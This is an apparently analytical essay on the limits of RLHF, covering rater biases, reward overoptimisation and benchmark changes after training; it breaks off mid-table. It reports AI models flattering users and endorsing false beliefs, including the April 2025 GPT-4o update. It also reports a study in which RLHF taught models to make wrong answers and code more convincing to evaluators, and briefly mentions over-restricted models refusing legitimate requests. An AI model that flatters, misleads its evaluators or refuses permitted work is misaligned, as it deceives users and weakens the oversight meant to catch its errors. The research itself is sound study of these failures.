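The best-known case of a machine doing better without human examples is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind. David Silver, who later co-wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, led the work. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues warned that training on expert data may limit how well a system can perform. The Chinese company DeepSeek has since made a similar argument about human-written examples of reasoning.

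AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and played against itself. Before each move it searched ahead, using its neural network to decide which continuations to explore. The search usually found better moves than the network alone would have chosen, so the researchers trained the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game. The improved network then made the next search better. The program played 4.9 million games over three days.

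For comparison, the researchers trained a second network with the same architecture to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted both human moves and the winners of professional games better than the self-taught network did. But the self-taught player was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours. A test that scored Go programs by how closely they matched human experts would have ranked the weaker player higher.

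After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute its strength to being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". During training it rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that human players use, and eventually favored variations that nobody had known.

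AlphaGo Zero's predecessors, however, surpassed human players despite learning from human examples. The version that beat Lee Sedol started from human games and then improved by reinforcement learning. A later version, AlphaGo Master, used much the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero, but with human data and some hand-designed features. It beat the strongest professionals 60–0 online, then lost 89 games to 11 to a larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. So a model that starts by imitating people can go far beyond them if it then learns from a better signal. Starting from human data may still have held AlphaGo Master back, but the comparison isn't clean because Master also used hand-designed features.

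That better signal was the result of the game. The rules of Go determine who won, and anyone can apply them, even people who could never have found the winning moves.

### Judging and demonstrating

Defenders of RLHF can make a similar point about human raters. In SFT people have to write good answers, but in RLHF they only have to judge them, which is often much easier. For example, factoring 8,633 takes some work, but checking that it equals 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. On this view, RLHF is limited by what people can recognise as good, which may be far better than what they can produce.

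A little algebra shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a model answers each question correctly with probability $p$ and writes two independent answers. A judge picks one of them. When exactly one is right, the judge picks it with probability $q$. The chance that the chosen answer is right is $p^2 + 2p(1-p)q$, so the gain over a single answer is

$$p(1-p)(2q-1)$$

If the model is right 85% of the time, and a judge shown one right and one wrong answer picks the right one 75% of the time, the answers chosen from pairs are right about 91% of the time. The judge therefore raises accuracy by more than six points, whereas copying the answers of a supervisor who was right 75% of the time lowered this model's accuracy by ten. The formula does not include how often the judge could have answered the question alone, so the judge only has to choose better than a coin toss to improve on the model's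 accuracy.

When $q$ drops below one half, every round of selection makes the model worse. This might well happen on only some questions. A judge could pick the right answer 90% of the time on easy questions but 40% of the time on hard ones, where the wrong answer looks more convincing. Experiments have found that raters can be misled in this way. Strong optimisation makes the problem more serious because it can turn even a narrow majority into near certainty. If the judges prefer the wrong answer on a quarter of question types, an idealised RLHF run ends at 75% accuracy, just like the student of the ignorant proofreader.

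RLHF can train a model to give better answers than its raters could have written. But on questions where raters reliably prefer a wrong answer, it will push the model towards that answer, even if the model was right to begin with.

### When the answer key is wrong

Judges also lose their advantage when they grade an answer by comparing it with their own solution, because they are then limited by what they can demonstrate. This matters now in maths and science, though it mattered little when an expert's solution was nearly always more reliable than a model's.

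Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics for *TheoPhysEval*. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. The researchers compared each model's final answer with the specialist's. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the problems when it could search the web and write programs, at an average cost of under $3. None of the other models tested solved the remaining problem.

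The model's score looked lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In every case, the corrected solution agreed with the model.

These cases are mixed evidence that people can judge answers they couldn't produce. The specialists failed to produce the right answer but recognised it when they looked again. However, this required expertise in exactly the right subfield, a reason to doubt their own work, and time to recheck a long calculation. A rater comparing answers to dozens of prompts a day has none of these. Rechecking the answers that disagree with the key also can't reveal a mistake that the model and the expert both made.

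The same problem limits RLVR, because someone has to supply the solutions that the program checks against. If the faulty physics solutions had been part of a training set, the model would have earned no reward for its correct answers and full reward for repeating the experts' errors.

It is hard to say how often this happens. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six sets of physics questions. Of the 308 errors they classified, the physicists blamed 194 on the questions or reference answers, 95 on the grading, and only 19 on the model. The 194 include ambiguous questions and missing assumptions, not only wrong reference answers. The audit also doesn't show how common bad questions are overall, because for four of the six sets the physicists looked only at questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, had failed every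 attempt, and bad questions would be overrepresented among those.

CMT-Benchmark, one of the other sets, gives a better idea of the scale. It has 50 expert-written questions on condensed matter. The auditors checked them all, repaired 29, dropped one and left 20 unchanged. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grading method. Some of the gain must come from clearer questions, but this error rate in specialists' questions suggests that ordinary training data also contains plenty of wrong answers. Ansari and colleagues warn that optimising against flawed material can penalise correct reasoning, and advise developers to choose training methods that tolerate some error in the feedback.

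For some problems, a mechanical check can replace the human answer key. Chandra and colleagues mention the Navier–Stokes problem, which AI solved in 2026. OpenAI published a formal proof, which a computer can check step by step, much as the rules of Go determine who has won. Other parts of research have no such check. When Chandra and colleagues asked AI agents to propose new physics problems, they thought the agents dwelt on details that a human might find uninteresting. That judgment can only be checked against what physicists find interesting, and physicists do not fully agree on that.

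## What human raters reward besides correctness

RLHF pushes a model further towards a wrong answer when raters prefer that answer more strongly and when training optimises harder for their preferences. The exact solution to the RLHF objective shows how these two factors combine. Researchers have measured raters' preferences for qualities other than correctness, including length, formatting, a confident or cheerful tone, and agreement with the user.

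### How training enlarges a small preference

The objective averages over prompts, so we can solve it for one prompt $x$ at a time. The KL penalty is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the model's own answers, so training looks for the probabilities that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a quantity to minimise. Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $\exp(r/\beta)$, everything then fits inside one logarithm:

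$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}$$

The values in the denominator don't add up to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues divide them by their total, $Z(x)$, which gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*]-\log Z(x)$. Training can't change $Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt, the reference model and the rewards. The KL term is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

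This is the reweighting described earlier. The higher an answer's reward, the more its probability grows relative to the others, and a smaller $\beta$ strengthens the effect.

Suppose a model gives one of two answers to a question. The correct answer is plain and has probability 0.6 and reward 1. The wrong answer is more pleasing and has probability 0.4 and reward 1.5. With $\beta = 0.5$, the correct answer gets a weight of $0.6\,e^{2}\approx 4.4$ and the wrong one gets $0.4\,e^{3}\approx 8.0$, so the correct answer's probability falls to about 36%. With $\beta = 5$, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.54, and the correct answer's probability falls only to about 58%.

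| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 40% |
| $\beta = 5$ | 58% | 42% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 48% | 52% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 36% | 64% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 1% | 99% |

A reward model would learn this half-point difference if 62% of raters chose the wrong answer. The raters are equally biased in every row of the table, but the harm grows from almost nothing to almost total as the penalty weakens. The harm depends on the difference in reward divided by $\beta$, so a slight bias can do as much damage as a large one when $\beta$ is small enough. If only 52.5% of raters chose the wrong answer, the difference in reward would be 0.1, and training with $\beta = 0.1$ would again leave the correct answer at 36%.

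Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with $\exp(r/\beta)$ across the starting model's answers. Their formula also shows that a model has some protection if it already gives the right answer with high probability. If the correct answer in our example had started at 99%, training with $\beta = 0.5$ would lower it only to 97%, but training with $\beta = 0.1$ would lower it to 40%.

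In practice, training only approximates this optimum, and reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons. The formula is therefore a more reliable guide to which way training shifts a model than to how far.

### Length, formatting and tone

Length is the best-documented of these preferences. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, ran RLHF on three datasets and concluded that much of the apparent improvement came from longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) shows the same preference in votes from people who compared two models' answers during their own conversations. An answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer.

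Longer answers may be better, so these figures don't prove that raters reward length for its own sake. Operators of public rankings have tried to separate the effects of length and quality statistically. On Chatbot Arena, a website run by the group LMSYS, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site calculates a strength for each model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which is also used to train reward models. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added terms to the formula for differences in length, headings, bold text and lists, so that a model gets less credit for winning with a longer answer.

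In LMSYS's analysis, length had a coefficient of 0.249, while the three formatting features had coefficients between 0.019 and 0.031. Between equally strong models, a one-unit lead on the normalised length measure would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. Formatting seemed to matter more when LMSYS left length out, probably because longer answers tend to contain more formatting.

The adjustment dropped GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. In September 2025, Scale AI found smaller shifts among newer models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 1st to 4th, mostly because of its long answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat rose from 2nd to 1st.

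Adjusting a ranking for length can remove credit for useful reasoning, as LMSYS acknowledges, so an adjusted ranking is still not a ranking by correctness. Scale AI's users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. The researchers suggest that people may associate a longer wait with more careful thought, but acknowledge that an unmeasured factor could explain the preference. The effects of style vary by task. In August 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site (by then renamed) made ordinary scoring the default for its search ranking because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat.

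Tone also affects votes. Arena had a language model label the tone of each answer, and very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative ones. Very negative answers did surprisingly well, probably because some users had asked the model to insult them. When Arena adjusted for tone and emoji as well as formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Arena had already said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have disclosed that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

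People's votes can also fail to reflect a difference in ability. Scale AI compared versions of Claude with and without extended thinking, which gives the model more computation before it answers. The thinking versions did better on difficult prompts but about the same on easier ones. Most prompts were easier, and only 4% were reasoning tasks, so the thinking versions had no consistent advantage overall. Training a reward model on votes like these would do little to make it favour the stronger reasoner.

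Reward models also prefer confident wording. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one that led a standard ranking. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers and left the rest of the text the same. All five models preferred an unhedged wrong answer to a hedged wrong answer. When the correct answer contained the hedge, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Training a language model with such a reward would discourage it from admitting doubt, even when the doubt was justified.

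### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by endorsing a false belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in Anthropic's published comparisons of helpful answers. They described each pair of answers by 23 features and fitted a regression to predict which answer the rater chose. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices not used to fit it, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Other things being equal, raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs.

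*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, suggests that raters have a modest preference for answers that agree with the user. The researchers had a language model place answers on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it, then checked whether raters had preferred the more agreeable answer in each pair.

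| Source of the comparisons | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena (site visitors) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

Some of this agreement is appropriate because the user is right. For valid factual claims, the gap in favour of the more agreeable answer was more than 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Agreement is worrying when the user is wrong, and the datasets differ sharply in those cases. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of the more agreeable answer in Chatbot Arena, but 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment.

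The formula gives a rough estimate of how much training could widen these gaps. Excluding ties, HH-RLHF raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time. If agreement alone accounted for this preference in a reward model, the more agreeable answer would score about 0.35 higher, and an ideal policy with $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply its odds by about 35. The same calculation for Community Alignment gives a factor of less than three. These figures are only illustrative, because more agreeable answers may also be better in other ways.

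Shapira and colleagues measured the effect on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The endorsements scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then sampled several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the formula predicts, sampling more answers made the selected one more likely to be sycophantic on the questions where endorsements had scored higher, and less likely on the majority, where corrections had scored higher.

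*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) offers the strongest evidence against preference training being the main cause of sycophancy. It tests three openly documented models at every stage of training on three measures of sycophancy, which makes nine comparisons. After SFT, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. The preference stage raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. One of the largest increases came later, during RLVR, when OLMo 3's score on a test of agreeing with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

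Even when a problem arises during SFT, human preferences may still have contributed to it, because SFT may use answers that raters selected. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, first fine-tuned four small models on the preferred answers from Anthropic's comparisons, then applied PPO or DPO. The models' rate of agreement with stereotyped statements rose from below 40% to above 80%, mostly during SFT. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to agree with whatever the user claimed.

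### When a higher reward means a worse answer

A reward model is an imperfect copy of its raters, so it adds errors of its own. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied these errors by using a "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained other reward models on comparisons the gold model had labelled. They then optimised answers against a trained model while tracking the gold score, which an ordinary project would not have.

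The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the learned model's score kept improving. They called this overoptimisation. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple curve:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on factors such as the size of the reward model. The score is zero for the starting model, peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, and returns to zero at $d=e^{a/b}$, where $d$ is about 2.7 times as large as at the peak and the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large. Training to that point would lose everything the earlier training had gained.

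*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the gold score, the curve fitted these methods well. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clear law for its effect. DeepSeek has since described a case in which reward rose while coding scores fell.

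These curves measure how far a reward model departs from the gold model it was meant to copy. The experiment treated the gold model's preferences as the truth, so it could not detect bias in the human raters the gold model stood in for. Measuring that bias requires real raters and questions with known answers.

### Answers that are more convincing but no more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes such an experiment on two tasks. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program for a competition-style problem. Both tasks had reliable answer keys. Several people working without a time limit had agreed on the reading answers, and each program had to pass a set of tests, 34 on average.

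The researchers trained two models of about 7 billion parameters on the tasks with SFT, then with PPO. For the reading task they tried two reward models, a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and a task-specific one trained on the judgements of people who had assessed similar arguments without a time limit. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they designed the programming reward to imitate how people check code. Because evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the reward required a program to pass only the two easiest tests.

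The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The researchers trained them, removed the careless ones, and paid more for correct judgements. For each task, the evaluators judged answers to 250 questions without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. They had 3 minutes for each reading question and 10 minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests.

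| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in true accuracy | Barely increased | Barely increased | Barely increased |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted (false positives) | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

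The false-positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in question difficulty doesn't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong on 58.5% of their judgements after RLHF, which is worse than random guessing. Reduced effort doesn't explain this either, since they used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions both before and after, and spent slightly longer on programs from the RLHF model (558 seconds against 540).

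Wen and colleagues found that the reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but its inventions were more believable afterward. It also stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. After training, wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on tests instead of reading the code. One of these programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem was also wrong, but it passed 58.3% of the full set and usually failed the evaluator's first test.

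In a further run, the researchers rewarded correctness directly. True accuracy rose, while human approval rose only slightly or even fell, and false positives increased much less than before. This is the most useful result for the ceiling claim because it shows that the models had room to improve and that rewarding an imitation of human approval did not produce that improvement. The evaluation covered only 160 of the questions, but the runs being compared differed only in the reward.

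The experiment does not show a loss of capability, since true accuracy never fell. Few people can read a passage of that length in the three minutes allowed, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's own argument. The models were also small by current standards, and the results might differ with expert evaluators or much more time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI described the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version flattered users, and it also endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. About 500 million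 people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked helpful when tested separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had been "holding sycophancy in check". It thought the user ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, since people sometimes favour agreeable answers, but it did not publish an experiment isolating their effect.

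The checks before release also relied partly on what users liked. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. When the same preference shapes both training and testing, a model that has learned to please people will look like a better model.

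The model became worse at telling people when they are mistaken, which mathematics and coding scores hardly measure. OpenAI reported no fall in those scores, so this was not an alignment tax in the usual sense.

### Whether better feedback removes the problem

Defenders of RLHF can reply that these are faults in the feedback, which developers can improve by choosing better raters, giving them AI assistance, or correcting the reward model.

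The Community Alignment figures show that a strong preference for agreement is not inevitable, which supports the case for better raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that the result depends on the raters and their instructions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that bias will be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since a rater who shares the user's mistake will prefer to see it confirmed.

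Expertise and time have not by themselves stopped raters from rewarding qualities other than correctness. More than half of Scale AI's users had an advanced or professional degree, and they still favoured longer answers. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the task-specific reward model learned from judgments people made without a time limit, but training a language model with it still made wrong answers more convincing.

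AI assistance might help raters find errors they would otherwise miss. Researchers have tried having models break a task into parts, write test cases, criticise an answer or debate each other. Wen and colleagues reviewed this work in 2024 and found that most of it had not been tested on subtle, misleading errors. They also tried an automatic detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at catching programs from a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own RLHF model.

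Replacing human raters with an AI judge can reintroduce the same bias through the judge's instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from AI judges, using marking criteria that either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher with the criteria that emphasised these values. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

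Correcting reward models has worked better, though usually against one bias at a time. Developers have worked for years on the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models have the opposite fault, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their method finds a direction in the reward model's internal activity that separates, for example, hedged answers from direct ones, and removes it. The method reduced biases about length, uncertainty and the order of answers without a significant loss of general accuracy. It did not work well for sycophancy, which does not seem to correspond to a single direction.

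Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a modern reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They used four random seeds for each setting. The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the loss rather than ordinary RLHF. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from shorter answers leaving the model less room to work things out.

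Developers could easily miss this kind of substitution. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can show whether a bias has disappeared or moved, because a moved bias appears only in the new answers that the trained model writes. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed reported the evidence needed to tell the two apart, though some may still work.

Shapira and colleagues propose the most precise correction, which is to penalize agreement with a false belief just enough that training doesn't make such agreement more common. In the earlier example with two answers, a penalty of 0.5 would cancel the wrong answer's extra reward and return the correct answer to 60%. They prove that this correction changes the ordinary RLHF result as little as possible, but they have not trained a model with it. To apply the penalty, a developer would have to detect agreement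 reliably and know which of the user's beliefs are false.

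## Comparisons of a model before and after RLHF

Since 2022, several developers have published scores for the same model before and after RLHF. InstructGPT's score fell by half on one test and tripled on another. Later models changed less. Some newer projects publish scores after each stage of post-training, so readers can see where a loss began.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues tested the base model GPT-3 and three models trained from it, all with 175 billion parameters. The table gives their scores on four public tests, first with only the question in the prompt and then with worked examples before it. DROP consists of questions about a short passage, such as which age group in a city is the second largest. SQuAD also uses passages, but some of its questions have no answer in the text. HellaSwag gives four possible endings to a description of an everyday scene.

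| Test | Worked examples | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | None | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | 4 | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuAD | None | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD | 4 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| French to English | None | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English | 15 | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | None | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
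| HellaSwag | 15 | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Without examples in the prompt, the DROP score fell by 14.4 points from GPT-3 to the RLHF model. Of those points, 11.7 were lost during SFT, before any reinforcement learning. With four worked examples in the prompt, the SFT model did as well as GPT-3, and the whole loss came after SFT. SFT probably left the model's reading ability intact but made it worse at working out what kind of answer a question called for when the prompt had no examples.

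SQuAD and translation follow a different pattern. On both, most of the loss appears between the SFT and RLHF columns, with or without examples.

The models in those two columns come from different SFT runs, though. The SFT model in the table made 16 passes over the contractors' demonstrations. Reinforcement learning started from another SFT model, which made two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The published benchmark scores don't include that second SFT model, so the effect of reinforcement learning alone could be larger or smaller than the table suggests.

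Scoring could also account for some of the losses. For DROP and SQuAD, the researchers used F1, which rewards an answer for sharing words with a short reference answer and penalises extra words. If the reference is "25 to 44", the reply "The age group 25 to 44 had the second most people" earns about half marks. The software also cut off every answer at its first line break, so a model that wrote an introductory line would lose its answer. Worked examples reduce both problems because they show the model how short an answer should be. The rows with examples are therefore more reliable, and the SQuAD score still falls by nearly 18 points there.

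HellaSwag avoids the problem because the model doesn't have to write anything. The software picks the ending to which the model assigns the highest probability. Without examples, the score fell from 78.1 to 74.3. With about 10,000 questions, that drop is too large to be chance, but SFT again accounts for most of it.

The score tripled on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of answers that were both true and informative was 25% for GPT-3, 27% after SFT and 75% after RLHF. Some of this improvement depends on the prompt. When the researchers told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, 88% of the RLHF model's answers counted as true, but only 38% were also informative.

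### Mixing pretraining text back in

The last column of the table comes from a method called PPO-ptx, which Ouyang and colleagues developed to reverse the losses. It adds a third term to the RLHF objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is a passage of pretraining text, and the new term grows as the model assigns the passage a higher probability. Each update therefore combines a step towards higher reward with a step of ordinary pretraining. The researchers used eight pretraining passages for every answer the model wrote during RLHF, which doubled the training time, and set the weight $\gamma$ to 27.8.

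They also tried simply strengthening the KL penalty on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Even at 100 times its usual strength, the penalty did not restore the DROP and SQuAD scores, and it greatly reduced the reward. The same model recovered on both tests when the pretraining coefficient $\gamma$ was 20 or more. The KL penalty only limits changes on the RLHF prompts, whereas pretraining text covers a much wider range.

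At full size, PPO-ptx raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's and, when the prompt included examples, fully restored the SQuAD score. With examples, DROP and translation scores remained two to three points below GPT-3's. Without examples, DROP recovered only 2.2 of the 14.4 points it had lost. In the version with 6 billion parameters, adding pretraining text lowered the DROP score without examples from 12.3 to 10.6. PPO-ptx also reduced the gain on TruthfulQA, where the share of true and informative answers fell from 75% to 69%.

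Longer training also made the repair less effective. When the researchers doubled the training length for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, its DROP and SQuAD scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

These losses may have mattered little to customers, since classification and question answering made up only about 18% of their requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time over those of GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt. Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* notes that such preference figures leave out the downside of content restrictions, which may lead a model to refuse legitimate requests.

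### Do larger models lose less?

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic got a more favourable result in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They trained models of up to 52 billion parameters on crowdworkers' judgements of which answers were more helpful or more harmful. Because they did not use SFT on human demonstrations, their before-and-after comparison mixes fewer kinds of training than InstructGPT's.

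They averaged the scores from seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language. The small models scored much lower after RLHF. When given no worked examples, the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored higher than their base models, and with examples they scored about the same. TriviaQA, which asks short factual questions, was the exception among the individual tests. Askell and colleagues had already seen a similar pattern on programming problems when they gave models a long prompt instead of training them.

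Bai and colleagues call the improvement an "alignment bonus". But if the two models perform equally well once both are given examples, RLHF may have taught the larger models to understand a question without examples, rather than adding to what they know. That would be the reverse of what SFT did to GPT-3 on DROP. The results are better evidence that the large models lost nothing than that they gained something. Another finding looks more like a gain. RLHF on ordinary conversation improved the programming scores of models already trained on code, which the researchers attribute to better instruction following.

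InstructGPT's scores don't fit the researchers' view that large models tolerate RLHF better because they forget less when they learn something new. With examples in the prompt, RLHF without pretraining text lowered SQuAD scores by 10.8 points for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 10.0 for the 6-billion one and 17.8 for the 175-billion one. The largest model also lost the most on DROP and translation.

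The choice of tests could explain some of the disagreement. Five of Anthropic's seven tests are multiple-choice, while InstructGPT's worst losses came on tasks where the model had to write its own answer. TriviaQA, the exception among Anthropic's results, also requires a written answer. The reward models also differed. OpenAI's had 6 billion parameters regardless of the size of the model being trained, so the largest InstructGPT model was trained with a reward model about a thirtieth of its size. Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models were more robust. Neither paper tests these explanations.

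Bai and colleagues warned that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. This is a serious limitation of the evidence on RLHF, because most well-controlled experiments use models of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

### GPT-4's exams

GPT-4's average score on 28 multiple-choice exams rose by only 0.3 points after RLHF, with scores rising on 13 exams and falling on 15. OpenAI gave each exam equal weight, so a maths competition with 25 questions counted as much as a medical exam with 1,080. Weighting the exams by their number of questions turns the gain into a loss of about 0.2 points, so the overall change is close to zero either way.

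Most of the large score changes were on short exams. Only four exams had more than 100 questions, and none of their scores changed by more than 3.2 points. The score on the medical exam fell from 77.9% to 74.7%, while scores on three sommelier exams rose by between 1.7 and 3.0 points. The improvement in chemistry may be real despite the short exams, because scores rose on two separate ones, from 58.3% to 71.7% on the Advanced Placement exam and from 51.7% to 63.3% on a chemistry olympiad exam.

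The comparison controls for format fairly well, since the prompts included worked answers with explanations. It is less useful for isolating the effect of human preferences, because the "after" model also learned from written rules. During RLHF, OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 partly using classifiers built from GPT-4 itself, which checked answers against rules about matters such as when to refuse.

Accuracy stayed level after post-training, but calibration became significantly worse. OpenAI measured calibration on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, by comparing the probability the model gave to each answer with how often that answer was right. The base model's probabilities were highly accurate. Exam scores can't detect the change because they depend only on which answer the model chooses. If training raises the probability of the model's top answer from 60% to 95%, the model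 is still right just as often, but the probability is now too high.

### Open models, stage by stage

OpenAI's GPT-4 comparison covers all of post-training at once. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its models' intermediate checkpoints, so readers can compare the stages of post-training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give scores for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. They developed the base model using a separate set of tests, so the scores start after SFT. Each score is the mean of three runs.

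| Test | What it covers | After SFT | After DPO | After final RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
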